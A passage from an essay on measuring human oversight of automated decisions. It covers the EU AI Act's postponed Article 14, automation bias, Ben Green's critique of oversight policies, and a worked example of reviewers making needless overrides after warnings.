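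### A duty to make reviewers aware of their bias

The EU has postponed Article 14 of its AI Act, which contains the duty on automation bias mentioned in section two. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

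Awareness is a state of mind, which makes the duty hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning in the user manual should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also explain why a regulator would struggle to prove that bias had occurred. A single wrong approval could have many causes, so proof usually takes a pattern across many decisions, which an expert could look for in the timestamps. The regulator also needs to know what the right decisions would have been, and some questions have no agreed answer.

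In their example, the provider of a hiring tool promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A supervisor might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. The threshold in the technical documents therefore doesn't settle whether the supervisor should have intervened.

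None of these rules fixes a required edit rate, override rate, catch rate or review time.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS checklist | Self-assessment for EU institutions | Indicators such as error detection rate and override frequency | 10% of logs, as an example |
| Article 22A, UK GDPR | In force; guidance apparently still in draft | Meaningful human involvement, or safeguards for significant decisions | None |
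| Article 14, EU AI Act | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Effective oversight by people who can stay aware of automation bias | None |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI | Monitoring against the bank's own thresholds | None |
| House Bill 2175, Arizona | State law | Individual review of denials by a medical director | None |

### Can measured oversight prove compliance?

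The best argument for measuring oversight is the experience of the employers in the ICO's report. Most of them believed their managers were making the decisions, and a written policy would have supported that belief. Only evidence of what managers did with low-scoring candidates showed otherwise. On this view, an organisation that claims to have human review should have to show its catch rate, just as a factory has to show its safety test results.

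A bad result can be used against the organisation that measured it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that if automation bias occurs, that could itself be evidence that a provider or user of a high-risk system failed in its duty. A company that ran a seeded test and found a catch rate of 13.6%, as Anthropic did with paid testers, would then have documented its own failure, while a competitor that never tested would have nothing to disclose. The best reply is that the law could require the test and penalise organisations that don't run it or that ignore the result, so that companies would gain nothing by not testing.

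In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let the agencies and vendors responsible for those systems blame the person who approved the output. Instead of relying on reviewers by default, he would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before starting.

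The naviHealth case fits part of this criticism. If the reporting is right, staff were under pressure to agree with a prediction, while the company could say that the prediction did not determine any decision. Staff would then bear the responsibility for a stay that was too short, although they had the least freedom to extend it.

Supporters of measurement can answer that Green's proposal depends on it, because an agency can't show that oversight works without something like a catch rate. The experiments in section two suggest that many agencies would get a poor result. Removing the reviewer would also leave some people with nobody to stop an obviously wrong decision before it took effect. On blame, the EDPS checklist calls for failures to lead to a review of the whole system instead of scapegoating, and for operators to be able to halt the system without reprisal.

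Green's strongest response is that once an agency has bought a system and trained its staff, a low catch rate is more likely to lead to another training course than to the system's removal. Even an excellent catch rate can't show that the system should exist. If reviewers corrected every misapplied rule in a system that predicts which families will neglect their children, the public could still reasonably object to making those predictions.

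A third group warns against treating frequent corrections as proof of good oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act's focus on over-reliance could encourage providers to make reviewers too suspicious, for instance by showing them doubts about the system's outputs. This can do serious harm when the output is a decision, because changing a right decision makes it wrong.

Suppose the 500 outputs in the running example are decisions, and warnings raise the catch rate from 80% to 92% but also raise the needless edit rate from 2% to 10%.

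| Per week, 500 decisions | No review | Ordinary review | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 5.9% | 14.1% |
| AI errors that reviewers miss | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Right decisions that reviewers change | 0 | 9.5 | 47.5 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 25 | 14.5 | 49.5 |

The process now makes about twice as many wrong decisions as it would with no reviewers, even though the override rate has more than doubled and the catch rate has improved. A regulator looking at either rate would conclude that oversight had become stronger.

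Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the law may reflect a preference for keeping people in control, even if reviewers sometimes change decisions wrongly. A needless change is easier to accept when it favours the person affected, such as an unnecessary police patrol, than when it refuses someone a benefit. An organisation that offers figures as evidence of good oversight should therefore report the needless edit rate next to the catch rate, and say whether the needless changes helped or harmed the people affected.
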